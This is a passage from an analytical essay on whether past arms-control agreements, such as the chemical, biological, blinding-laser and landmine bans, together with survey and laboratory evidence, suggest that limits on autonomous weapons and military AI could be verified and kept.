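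These violations did not cause other countries to rebuild their chemical arsenals. The convention can apparently survive some cheating without the threat of retaliation in kind, probably because the major powers have better weapons and consider using gas disgraceful. Lamberth and Scharre describe the remaining users as pariah states.

A convention on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty of inspecting a large civilian industry. Inspectors of drone software would have no test as simple as comparing a chemical sample with a list of banned substances. Cheating would also be more alarming, because a hidden ability to make thousands of drones autonomous might change the balance between two great powers, while a few hidden tonnes of sarin would not.

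### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and over the next few years it destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

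At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme's reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with ways to deliver them.

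The United States had given Soviet officials some reason to doubt that it had ended its offensive programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they also sent messages through a double agent claiming that an offensive programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

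Historians disagree about how much this mattered, and one appears to have become more sceptical. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their long 2012 history of the programme, call the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to the book, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

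Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior managers of the programme. The false messages do not appear in Soviet Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and Soviet intelligence never identified a site of the supposed American work.

Both accounts may be right. Soviet leaders may have decided to expand the programme for other reasons, then produced more anthrax than they otherwise would have because they thought the Americans were producing it too. But the documents that record the decision are still secret, and Zilinskas adds that the Biopreparat employees who have talked lacked the clearance to know how their leaders made the decision. He also describes a motive unrelated to American compliance. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind,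 and its scientists used the promise of new weapons to bring genetic engineering into the country.

The case is therefore good evidence that an unverified promise can fail to reassure even when it is true, but weak evidence that proof of American compliance would have prevented the Soviet violation. If Soviet leaders wanted the weapons whatever the United States did, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections in America would not have changed their minds. Inspections in the Soviet Union might have done more, because a programme of that size would have been hard to hide from them. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, American intelligence on the programme during the 1970s was meagre and often of dubious value. Some Soviet officials in those years wrongly believed that the United States was violating the ban too.

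Better information came from people, such as the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory who defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close its germ weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. His military officials were also lying to him. In 1992 Russia promised to open its military laboratories to visits, but talks to arrange the visits failed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote.

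The United States did not resume its own programme when it learned the truth about the Soviet one. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Few governments would think they had as good a substitute for autonomous weapons, so governments might respond faster to a rival's cheating, or even to a rumour of it. The Soviet case is closer to military AI in how easily a state could hide the work. The laboratories looked civilian, the science was advancing quickly for medical reasons, and ambitious researchers gained from a military connection. A limit on AI weapons would also have to account for a leader who sincerely promises restraint without knowing what his armed forces are doing.

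### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which no army had used widely. The protocol is part of the CCW, the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. It applies to any laser "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of its combat functions. It allows lasers that measure distances or disable sensors, and it does not limit a laser's power or provide for inspections.

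Lamberth and Scharre see an advantage in defining the ban by purpose, because states have often misjudged how a new weapon would develop. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike could fail in the same way if jamming cut the drone off from its operator. A ban based on purpose doesn't rely on such predictions, but a state could keep similar hardware and claim it has a different purpose.

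Nearly everyone agrees that states have kept the ban on blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked "remarkably well to date". It is harder to say what would have happened without the ban, but some armed forces were interested in these weapons. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away, and the US Army had a rifle-mounted laser close to production until the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn. The ban probably ended a few programmes and kept others from starting.

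These projects were too small to amount to a race, though. A soldier with a rifle can already put an enemy out of action, so a blinding laser added little, and armies gave up a weapon they did not yet depend on. The protocol was shallow by the measure Downs and colleagues proposed, since most states had to change their plans very little. It shows that states can ban a weapon before it spreads if they do not expect to need it. States have also kept nuclear weapons off the seabed and military bases off the moon, where few urgently wanted to put them.

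A ban on autonomous weapons would be negotiated in the same forum as the protocol on blinding lasers, and it could also define the banned weapons by their purpose. But armed forces have more interest in autonomous weapons than they had in blinding lasers. Autonomy makes a drone harder to jam and lets one operator manage many drones, and no ordinary weapon offers the same advantages. The chance to act before armed forces depend on the technology is also passing, as several already use drones that can complete an attack without further instructions.

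### Landmines beside a rival that never joined

The campaign against anti-personnel mines began after the CCW failed to produce more than modest new limits. States that relied on mines could block anything stronger. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the UN's consensus procedure and invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

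The resulting Ottawa Convention bans making, storing, transferring and using these mines, and requires members to destroy their stocks within four years. It has no routine inspections, but members must report what they have destroyed. Annual Landmine Monitor figures cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) show that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines in total. For years even the major non-members largely avoided using these mines, and the United States stopped exporting them for 32 years. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), it broke that moratorium in 2024 by sending mines to Ukraine.

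In 2025 five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia gave notice that they would leave. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Each government had to explain its reasons to the other members, and the United Nations published the notices in 2025 under the titles *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*.

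| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Main reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines could help to slow an invasion, and Estonia needs the widest possible freedom of action |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No alternative can replace mines used together with other weapons |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would restrict an invader's movement, and Ukraine's membership did not protect it from Russian mines |
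| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Finland must be ready for long, large-scale warfare |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit the "military asymmetry" that Polish restraint created |

Four of the governments blamed Russia in their notices. Finland's notice did not name Russia, but President Alexander Stubb did in the *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* on the withdrawal. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a country outside the convention. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, argued in a ministry statement that limiting its own weapons unilaterally would put Estonia at a disadvantage.

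All five countries had accepted that disadvantage when they joined the convention. Russia, their neighbour, was already outside it and had an enormous stock of mines, yet they kept to the ban for between 12 and 22 years. The political scientist James Morrow, whom Lamberth and Scharre cite, found in a study of 48 wars that "unilateral restraint is rare". The five countries managed it in peacetime, probably because they did not expect to be invaded.

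Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed both that expectation and opinions of landmines. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how Russia built more than 800 kilometres of layered defences with dense minefields, which helped to stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. Many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows, so the battle is weaker evidence for the usefulness of anti-personnel mines, which it bans. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), attributes the Finnish reversal mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, and partly to political changes in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy.

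Finland wants mines to slow Russian troops rather than to match Russia's own mines, and would probably want them even if Russia had none. A Russian promise to join the convention might therefore have changed little unless it also made an invasion seem less likely. Still, Poland's notice refers to asymmetry, which suggests that a rival's refusal to join mattered politically because it made restraint look unfair as well as risky.

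The convention's rules on leaving also affected the timing. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country that is then in an armed conflict remains bound until the fighting ends. This rule prevented Ukraine, a member since 2005, from leaving, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Delval and Rogers find the suspension hard to justify because the convention exists to restrain armies in war. They think Ukraine's difficulty helps to explain why its neighbours left while they were still at peace. The rule was meant to prevent countries from leaving during a war, but it seems to have encouraged some to leave earlier. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons could lead nervous members to leave as soon as a war looked possible.

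Some countries that left the convention are preparing to produce mines. Poland plans to make anti-personnel mines and use them to defend its eastern border (Arab News, 2026, *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*). Finland is moving to restart its own production (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*), though Stubb promised to keep the mines in storage during peacetime. Belarus, Russia's ally, is still a member of the convention (Ivanova, 2026, *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*), even though neighbouring countries have left.

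Landmines resemble autonomous weapons in that no person decides to fire when they strike, and a ban on either could go ahead without the great powers. But campaigners against mines could point to decades of civilian deaths from a cheap weapon that many armies thought they could replace. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record yet, and armies expect them to become more useful. Armies may also need them to counter a rival's autonomous weapons, whereas they don't need mines to counter mines. A powerful state that stayed outside a ban on autonomous weapons would therefore put more pressure on the ban's members than one outside the mine ban does.

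Members might also leave a ban on autonomous weapons later than they left the ban on mines. Latvia had destroyed its mines by 2010 and needed time to acquire new ones before any war. A state that could make its existing drones autonomous with a software update could stay in the treaty until a crisis was well advanced. Its neighbours would know this, so its membership might not reassure them much.

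## Comparisons across many agreements

Past limits on ships, missiles, gas and mines each have several possible explanations, and a historian who studies only one limit can rarely rule any of them out. For example, armies may have kept gas off European battlefields because it was of little use or because the enemy could reply in kind. Comparing many agreements can help distinguish between such explanations. Researchers have compared bans from different centuries, sorted technologies by how easily states can inspect them, and used statistics to test whether countries that join a treaty behave differently from those that stay out.

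### Whether states want a limit and can keep it

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if states showed restraint in developing, producing, deploying or using the weapon. About 25 of the 44 fully or mostly succeeded by this standard, and six failed outright. The others collapsed, lasted only a short time, worked in part or left too little evidence to judge.

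Scharre and Lamberth explain the differences by how desirable and how feasible a limit is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against the suffering, indiscriminate killing or instability it causes. A limit is more feasible if it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in practice, states can see whether others are obeying it, and only a few states have to take part.

Two early cases show why the number of parties matters. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but every European prince had several armed rivals to persuade, and a crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. By the end of the twelfth century, European armies used crossbows widely. Guns were just as useful to Japan, and tens of thousands of its soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. But after one ruler had united the country, his government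 had no armed rival at home to persuade. In 1607 it moved all gunsmiths to a single city and then approved almost no orders for guns, a restriction that lasted about 250 years.

Clear limits also seem to help agreements last. Complete bans, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, have mostly lasted longer than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as those on submarines and bombing. The complicated treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are an exception, perhaps because they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. The two superpowers had no written agreement on neutron bombs but refrained from deploying them, while states broke binding rules on bombing cities.

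The list is more useful for generating ideas than for testing them. It records each attempt's legal status, motive and outcome but doesn't score desirability or feasibility, so readers cannot check how often those two criteria would have predicted the outcome. Knowing that states gave up a weapon also makes it easy to underrate the weapon's military value. And the list covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit, so its success rate is weak evidence about arms control in general, which Scharre and Lamberth call the exception rather than the rule.

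Small armed drones show how the tests apply to military AI. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. "No small armed drones" is almost as clear as "no gas", and a drone's warhead is easier to see than its algorithm. But armies would have to give up a cheap and useful weapon, including the drones that a person steers, and a great many states would have to join.

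A ban on only autonomous drones would be easier for armies to accept than a ban on all small drones, because they could keep the rest. But it would be much harder to verify, because a state could make its remaining drones autonomous by updating their software after inspectors left. Neither ban looks promising while armies expect small drones to matter in their next war.

### Technologies that resist inspection

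In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of an arms-control agreement. Their data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They divide some of these into separate periods because the technology changed, which gives 29 episodes.

They rate each episode high or low on distinguishability and on integration. For distinguishability, they consider whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. For integration, they consider how many uses the technology has and how much each additional unit costs, and they rate military and civilian life separately.

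| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes (long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970) | Agreements in 3 of 6 episodes (including nuclear and chemical technology) |
| **High integration** | Agreements in 16 of 16 episodes, though in 3 only because victors imposed them (including warships, aircraft and artillery) | Agreement in 1 of 5 episodes (biotechnology from 1953, but not cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006 or space technology from 1970) |

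Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". If a weapon looks like a civilian product, a rival needs close access to check what it is. If the same technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy, that access also exposes much else. The transparency–security trade-off is then at its worst, because the extensive monitoring that states need would also do the most harm to their security.

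Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 needed inspectors inside civilian plants. But inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

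The best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. When talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and used separate sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe point instead to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised the visible differences between the rockets. Better satellites and more distinct rockets probably both helped, since satellite photographs are of little use if missiles and space rockets look the same.

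Military and civilian uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to separate. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons, and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspectors. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had both come to rely on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but could not prove that the shuttle was harmless.

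The two countries signed SALT II, a treaty on easily recognised missiles, in June 1979, when the anti-satellite talks were already stuck. Their worsening relationship could also explain why those talks failed, but it is a weaker explanation on its own because the same governments could still agree on missiles.

The totals in the table are less convincing than these two histories. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. The count is so favorable partly because the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for technologies with one of the two problems, and either an agreement or a failure to reach one can fit that prediction. The dead zone contains just five episodes, and for motor vehicles there is no sign that states considered a limit. The only agreement in the dead zone, the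 ban on biological weapons, suggests that the dead zone may prevent verification without always preventing a treaty.

Researchers can also classify the same history in opposite ways. Vaynman and Volpe count the anti-satellite talks as a failure because they produced no agreement. Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons as a success because they judge that both superpowers tacitly held back from deploying them. For a government deciding whether to field a weapon early, a rival's actual restraint matters more than a signed agreement.

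### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect limits on its military uses to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that governments might do better to regulate what AI systems visibly do. For example, Scharre and Lamberth propose rules for how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships. States can check compliance with such rules without access to software, but they learn of a violation only when it happens. Like other limits on use, these rules also leave the weapons in place.

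However, the 24 technologies do not include AI as a whole. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that they left out components and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as semiconductors and electricity. Including these would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because states had little reason to limit them. Most military AI also improves other weapons, so the forecast extends a pattern found in complete weapons to a different kind of technology.

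Placing each application separately is probably more useful. Autonomous drones belong in the dead zone with other recent drones. A large uncrewed warship would be easier to limit, since other states could count such ships as they once counted battleships, even if they could not tell how much the software decided. Software that advises nuclear commanders is a harder case. It has few other uses, so by this theory a state should be fairly willing to let inspectors see it, yet it would be among the state's most closely guarded systems. Integration measures how many secrets an inspection might expose, but it may not reflect how important a single secret is.

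### Political change as an opening

The features of a technology change slowly, so they cannot explain why two rivals sign an agreement after refusing for a decade. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman looks for the explanation in domestic politics. The book catalogues about 225 formal arms-control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. Vaynman compares pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not, to test whether agreements were more likely after "domestic political volatility", such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest.

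Vaynman argues that such events make a government less sure of its beliefs about a rival. A government that thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat will not bother to negotiate. If a new leader takes power in the rival country and the estimate falls to 60 per cent, cheating is still more likely than not, but an agreement may be worth the risk if inspectors can catch a violation early. Vaynman calls this "risking". A government that puts the chance of cheating at only 10 per cent will be content with an informal understanding. If upheaval in the rival country raises the estimate to 40 per cent, the government may want a written agreement with light reporting, which Vaynman calls "hedging".

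The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the main example of risking. In September 1987, three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, who was weakened by scandal and an election defeat. The treaty required highly intrusive inspections. The Lahore Declaration of 1999, which followed changes of leadership in India and Pakistan, is an example of hedging.

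Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, an earlier version of the work, tested the argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, it found that leadership change and unrest each made an agreement more likely. The amount of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations, as the argument predicts.

This partly contradicts a common sceptical view. NIPP (2026), the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, presents the case that arms control follows a thaw and does not cause one. On this view, agreements fail while hostility is serious, and once it eases, rivals have less desire for arms and face fewer obstacles to a treaty. In Vaynman's account, rivals can sign while they still distrust each other, as long as they are no longer certain. Both views imply that agreements come at unusual moments, so if a new leader signs a treaty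 and then cuts weapons, the cuts may be due to the leader and not the treaty.

If the argument applies to military AI, a change of government in Washington, Moscow or Beijing could make a limit possible at short notice. But hostile rivals would risk agreeing to a limit only with strong monitoring, which weapons in the dead zone lack. Political change may therefore be more likely to produce lightly monitored agreements between states that already get on fairly well.

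### Whether joining a treaty changes conduct

States choose which treaties they join, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, so researchers cannot measure the NPT's effect simply by comparing members with non-members. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, while others may have wanted them and joined under pressure from allies, and researchers cannot tell the two groups apart from the data.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the most serious attempt to deal with this problem. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar likelihood of ratifying and were similar in other respects. In a given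 year, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons and members a 1.14 per cent chance. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A leader's private wish for a bomb, which governments take care to conceal, could be such a factor. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some of the programmes began, so changing a few dates can alter a finding. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

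Even if the effect is real, it may not come from reassurance. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports the argument that the treaty works partly by making states less uncertain about what others are doing. But members also face inspections, sanctions and sometimes the threat of force, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of reassurance. A limit on military AI might reassure governments and still have a much smaller effect than the treaty if nobody would punish a violation.

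A treaty's effect may also depend on whether a state has already started a weapons programme. The Rising Powers Initiative summarises a study that treats a nuclear programme as something a state can start, complete or abandon. The study found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. If the same were true of autonomous weapons, a treaty would do more to keep new countries out of the race than to slow those already in it.

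In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow examined conduct in war, where a state's restraint depends heavily on its enemy's. According to Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, his data cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow rated how well each side complied with the law in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

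Warring states were more likely to show restraint when both had ratified the relevant treaty, and each side's conduct then also followed the other's more closely. Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved. *Order within Anarchy*, the later book, adds that violations tend to come early in a war and that compliance is worse where individual soldiers have more chances to break the rules.

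Morrow treats a democracy's ratification as a signal, since the democracies that ratify are the ones that intend to comply, rather than as a random event whose effect he can isolate. This would be a flaw in a study of whether treaties change a state's intentions, but it is less of one if the aim is to reassure a rival, because ratification can show which states are willing to hold back even if it changes nobody's plans. The signal seems to carry no information when the state is not a democracy. On this evidence, other countries would learn little from ratification by China or Russia about how either would use autonomous weapons, unless they could observe its conduct and respond.

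### Successful limits and slower arming

None of these studies measures how fast states fielded their weapons or how much testing they skipped. Scharre and Lamberth's list comes closest to addressing racing, since it gives a motive for each limit. In nine cases the motives include preventing or limiting an arms race, and Scharre and Lamberth rate seven of the nine as successful or generally successful. Those seven are less encouraging than the count suggests, because they include bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon, where hardly anyone was racing. They also include the ban on biological weapons, during which the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme, and the series of nuclear limits that began with SALT I, under which both superpowers added thousands of warheads.

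An agreement can also reduce the weapons it covers while a country's overall arms effort falls by much less. *Ratification Premium*, a study of American politics and arms control, finds that when presidents with a reputation as doves cut the weapons a treaty covers, increases in other weapons partly offset the cuts. A researcher who counted only the weapons covered by the treaty would overstate the restraint.

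Ratings of success can also understate what an agreement achieved. Scharre and Lamberth call the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s "short lived", yet Coe and Vaynman credit them with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade. An agreement on autonomous weapons that collapsed after three years would count as a failure in most datasets, even if both sides had used the time to finish their tests.

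## Experiments with surveys, games and simulations

States choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to tell from their record whether an agreement changed their behavior or they already intended to act that way. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random who learns that a rival is arming, who can talk to an opponent and who can see the opponent's weapons. If the groups then behave very differently, the experimenter's change is the likely cause. But the participants are mostly members of the public, students or language models, and little depends on their choices.

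### What the public wants when a rival is arming

In spring 2025 the polling company Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether they supported developing AI-enabled weapons for use in military conflicts, and 39 per cent did while 48 per cent did not. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was working on such weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, and strong support doubled to 25 per cent. Brookings, an American think tank, had found the same pattern among 2,000 internet users in August 2018. Support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 per cent if adversaries were already doing so, and opposition fell from 39 to 25 per cent. The undecided share hardly changed, so nearly all of the net gain in support came from opponents.

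Both polls suggest that people's beliefs about a rival affect whether they want weapons, and an agreement would depend on this. But neither poll included a question about what people would want if a rival had verifiably stopped. Gallup describes American support as conditional on other nations developing the weapons first, but the 39 per cent figure does not measure support if no other country were building them. Many respondents probably assumed that China already was. Support might fall well below 39 per cent if respondents learned that China had stopped, or it might stay the same if people believe bad news about a rival more readily than good news.

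In a February 2026 US poll reported in ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026), 49 per cent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21 per cent favoured deployment.

Political scientists have argued over whether survey questions that supply context measure people's opinions or create them. More people oppose autonomous weapons than support them when asked without any context. Charli Carpenter found 55 per cent opposed in a survey of 1,000 Americans, described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries found 62 per cent opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), though a group campaigning for a ban had commissioned it. In a 2016 experiment by Michael Horowitz, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported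 them, but support rose among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz said that people's moral qualms disappear once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had tested only reasons to support autonomous weapons. No participant read about robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians, although people in Carpenter's own survey had raised such fears. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that the experiment was meant to test how firm the opposition was, so it used the arguments most likely to weaken it, which politicians would use anyway. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but Carpenter's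 objection still applies to research on arms control. If researchers tell people only about rivals that are arming, they can test whether alarm raises support for weapons but not whether reassurance lowers it.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 preprint, reports an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Those who read that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of such weapons, but their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield did not change.

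The researchers assigned the news at random, so it probably caused the rise in support for weapons. An agreement that reduced such news could therefore remove one source of pressure to build. The researchers conclude in their preprint that security concerns can override opposition to taboo weapons. However, fear of attack does not explain why news about allies also had an effect. Some people may take other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons are useful or respectable. An agreement with one rival would not change their minds if friendly countries kept building.

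Support for limits did not change, so a government could apparently respond to a rival's build-up and still have public backing for negotiations. The experiment also provides no evidence that an arms race increases public demand for arms control. However, a survey of this size could have missed a small change in either direction.

In 2019 researchers at GovAI, a centre for the study of AI governance, published an experiment on whether arguments could change Americans' views of a race with China. All participants in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing else, and the others read one of three short news articles:

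- A US security official urged heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned about an arms race that could increase the risk of catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking called for using AI for the good of all people, in an article that gave the same warning about war.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27 per cent on GovAI's estimate. The Hawking article contained the same warning about the risk of war but had no such effect, so the warning cannot be the whole explanation. Musk may have been a more persuasive messenger, or one of the six comparisons (three articles and two questions) may have shown an effect by chance. Many participants did not think that investing more ruled out cooperating with China to avoid a race, and answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. As in the 2025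 preprint, opinions on arming and on cooperating seem to be largely separate, whereas an agreement would require a country to arm less for the sake of cooperation.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using autonomous weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets had similar effects in all four countries. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 experiment with Americans, likewise found that attitudes depend on how error-prone people think the weapons are compared with human-operated systems. The public might therefore accept a delay to finish testing, even when the enemy is a hostile state. But Rosendorf's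 experiment did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so it does not contradict the finding that a rival's programme raises support.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. This is consistent with threats creating demand for it, though people who favour strong armed forces may also be more inclined to distrust Russia. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents see the risks as a reason their country needs the technology. The argument that AI rivals are in a trust dilemma depends on fear of the technology encouraging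 restraint, but these respondents do not seem to reason that way.

Ministers and officers decide when a weapon enters service, and they have intelligence reports that survey respondents don't see. Public opinion probably matters more when a legislature votes on a budget or a treaty than when a ministry decides whether to skip a test.

### Arms races in the laboratory

Laboratory games give people a real, if small, reason to fear each other. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one weapon for AU$1. In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to strike. The player with fewer weapons, whether attacker or victim, then lost all earnings so far and 90 per cent of any later ones. If they had the same number, both players suffered these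 losses.

Most players bought several weapons, even though a strike cost money and gained them nothing. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their opponents did too, would never have bought one. The table shows the results for four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on weapons per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's weapons | 29 | 13 | AU$7.22 |
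| Weapons are hidden | 29 | 3 | AU$7.60 |
| Weapons are visible and one player starts half a weapon ahead | 30 | 21 | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, but the players can also trade | 26 | 7 | AU$3.27 |

Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer. When players could see that they were ahead, they knew that a strike was safe, and the leader struck immediately in 9 of the 17 pairs where one player got ahead. One player also got ahead in 16 of the pairs with hidden weapons, but none of these players struck, because neither player in a pair knew who was ahead.

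This result counts against the assumption that openness calms a rivalry. Openness did not reduce arming either, since average spending was about the same in both versions. In pairs that stayed at peace, players spent more when weapons were visible (AU$10.38 against AU$7.96). Abbink and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive, because the peaceful pairs in the two versions may have contained different kinds of people.

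The players could see each other's strength, but they had made no promises and could not talk. The game therefore tested the effect of publishing the size of an arsenal, not of verifying an agreement. It supports having inspectors report only whether a state has kept its promise.

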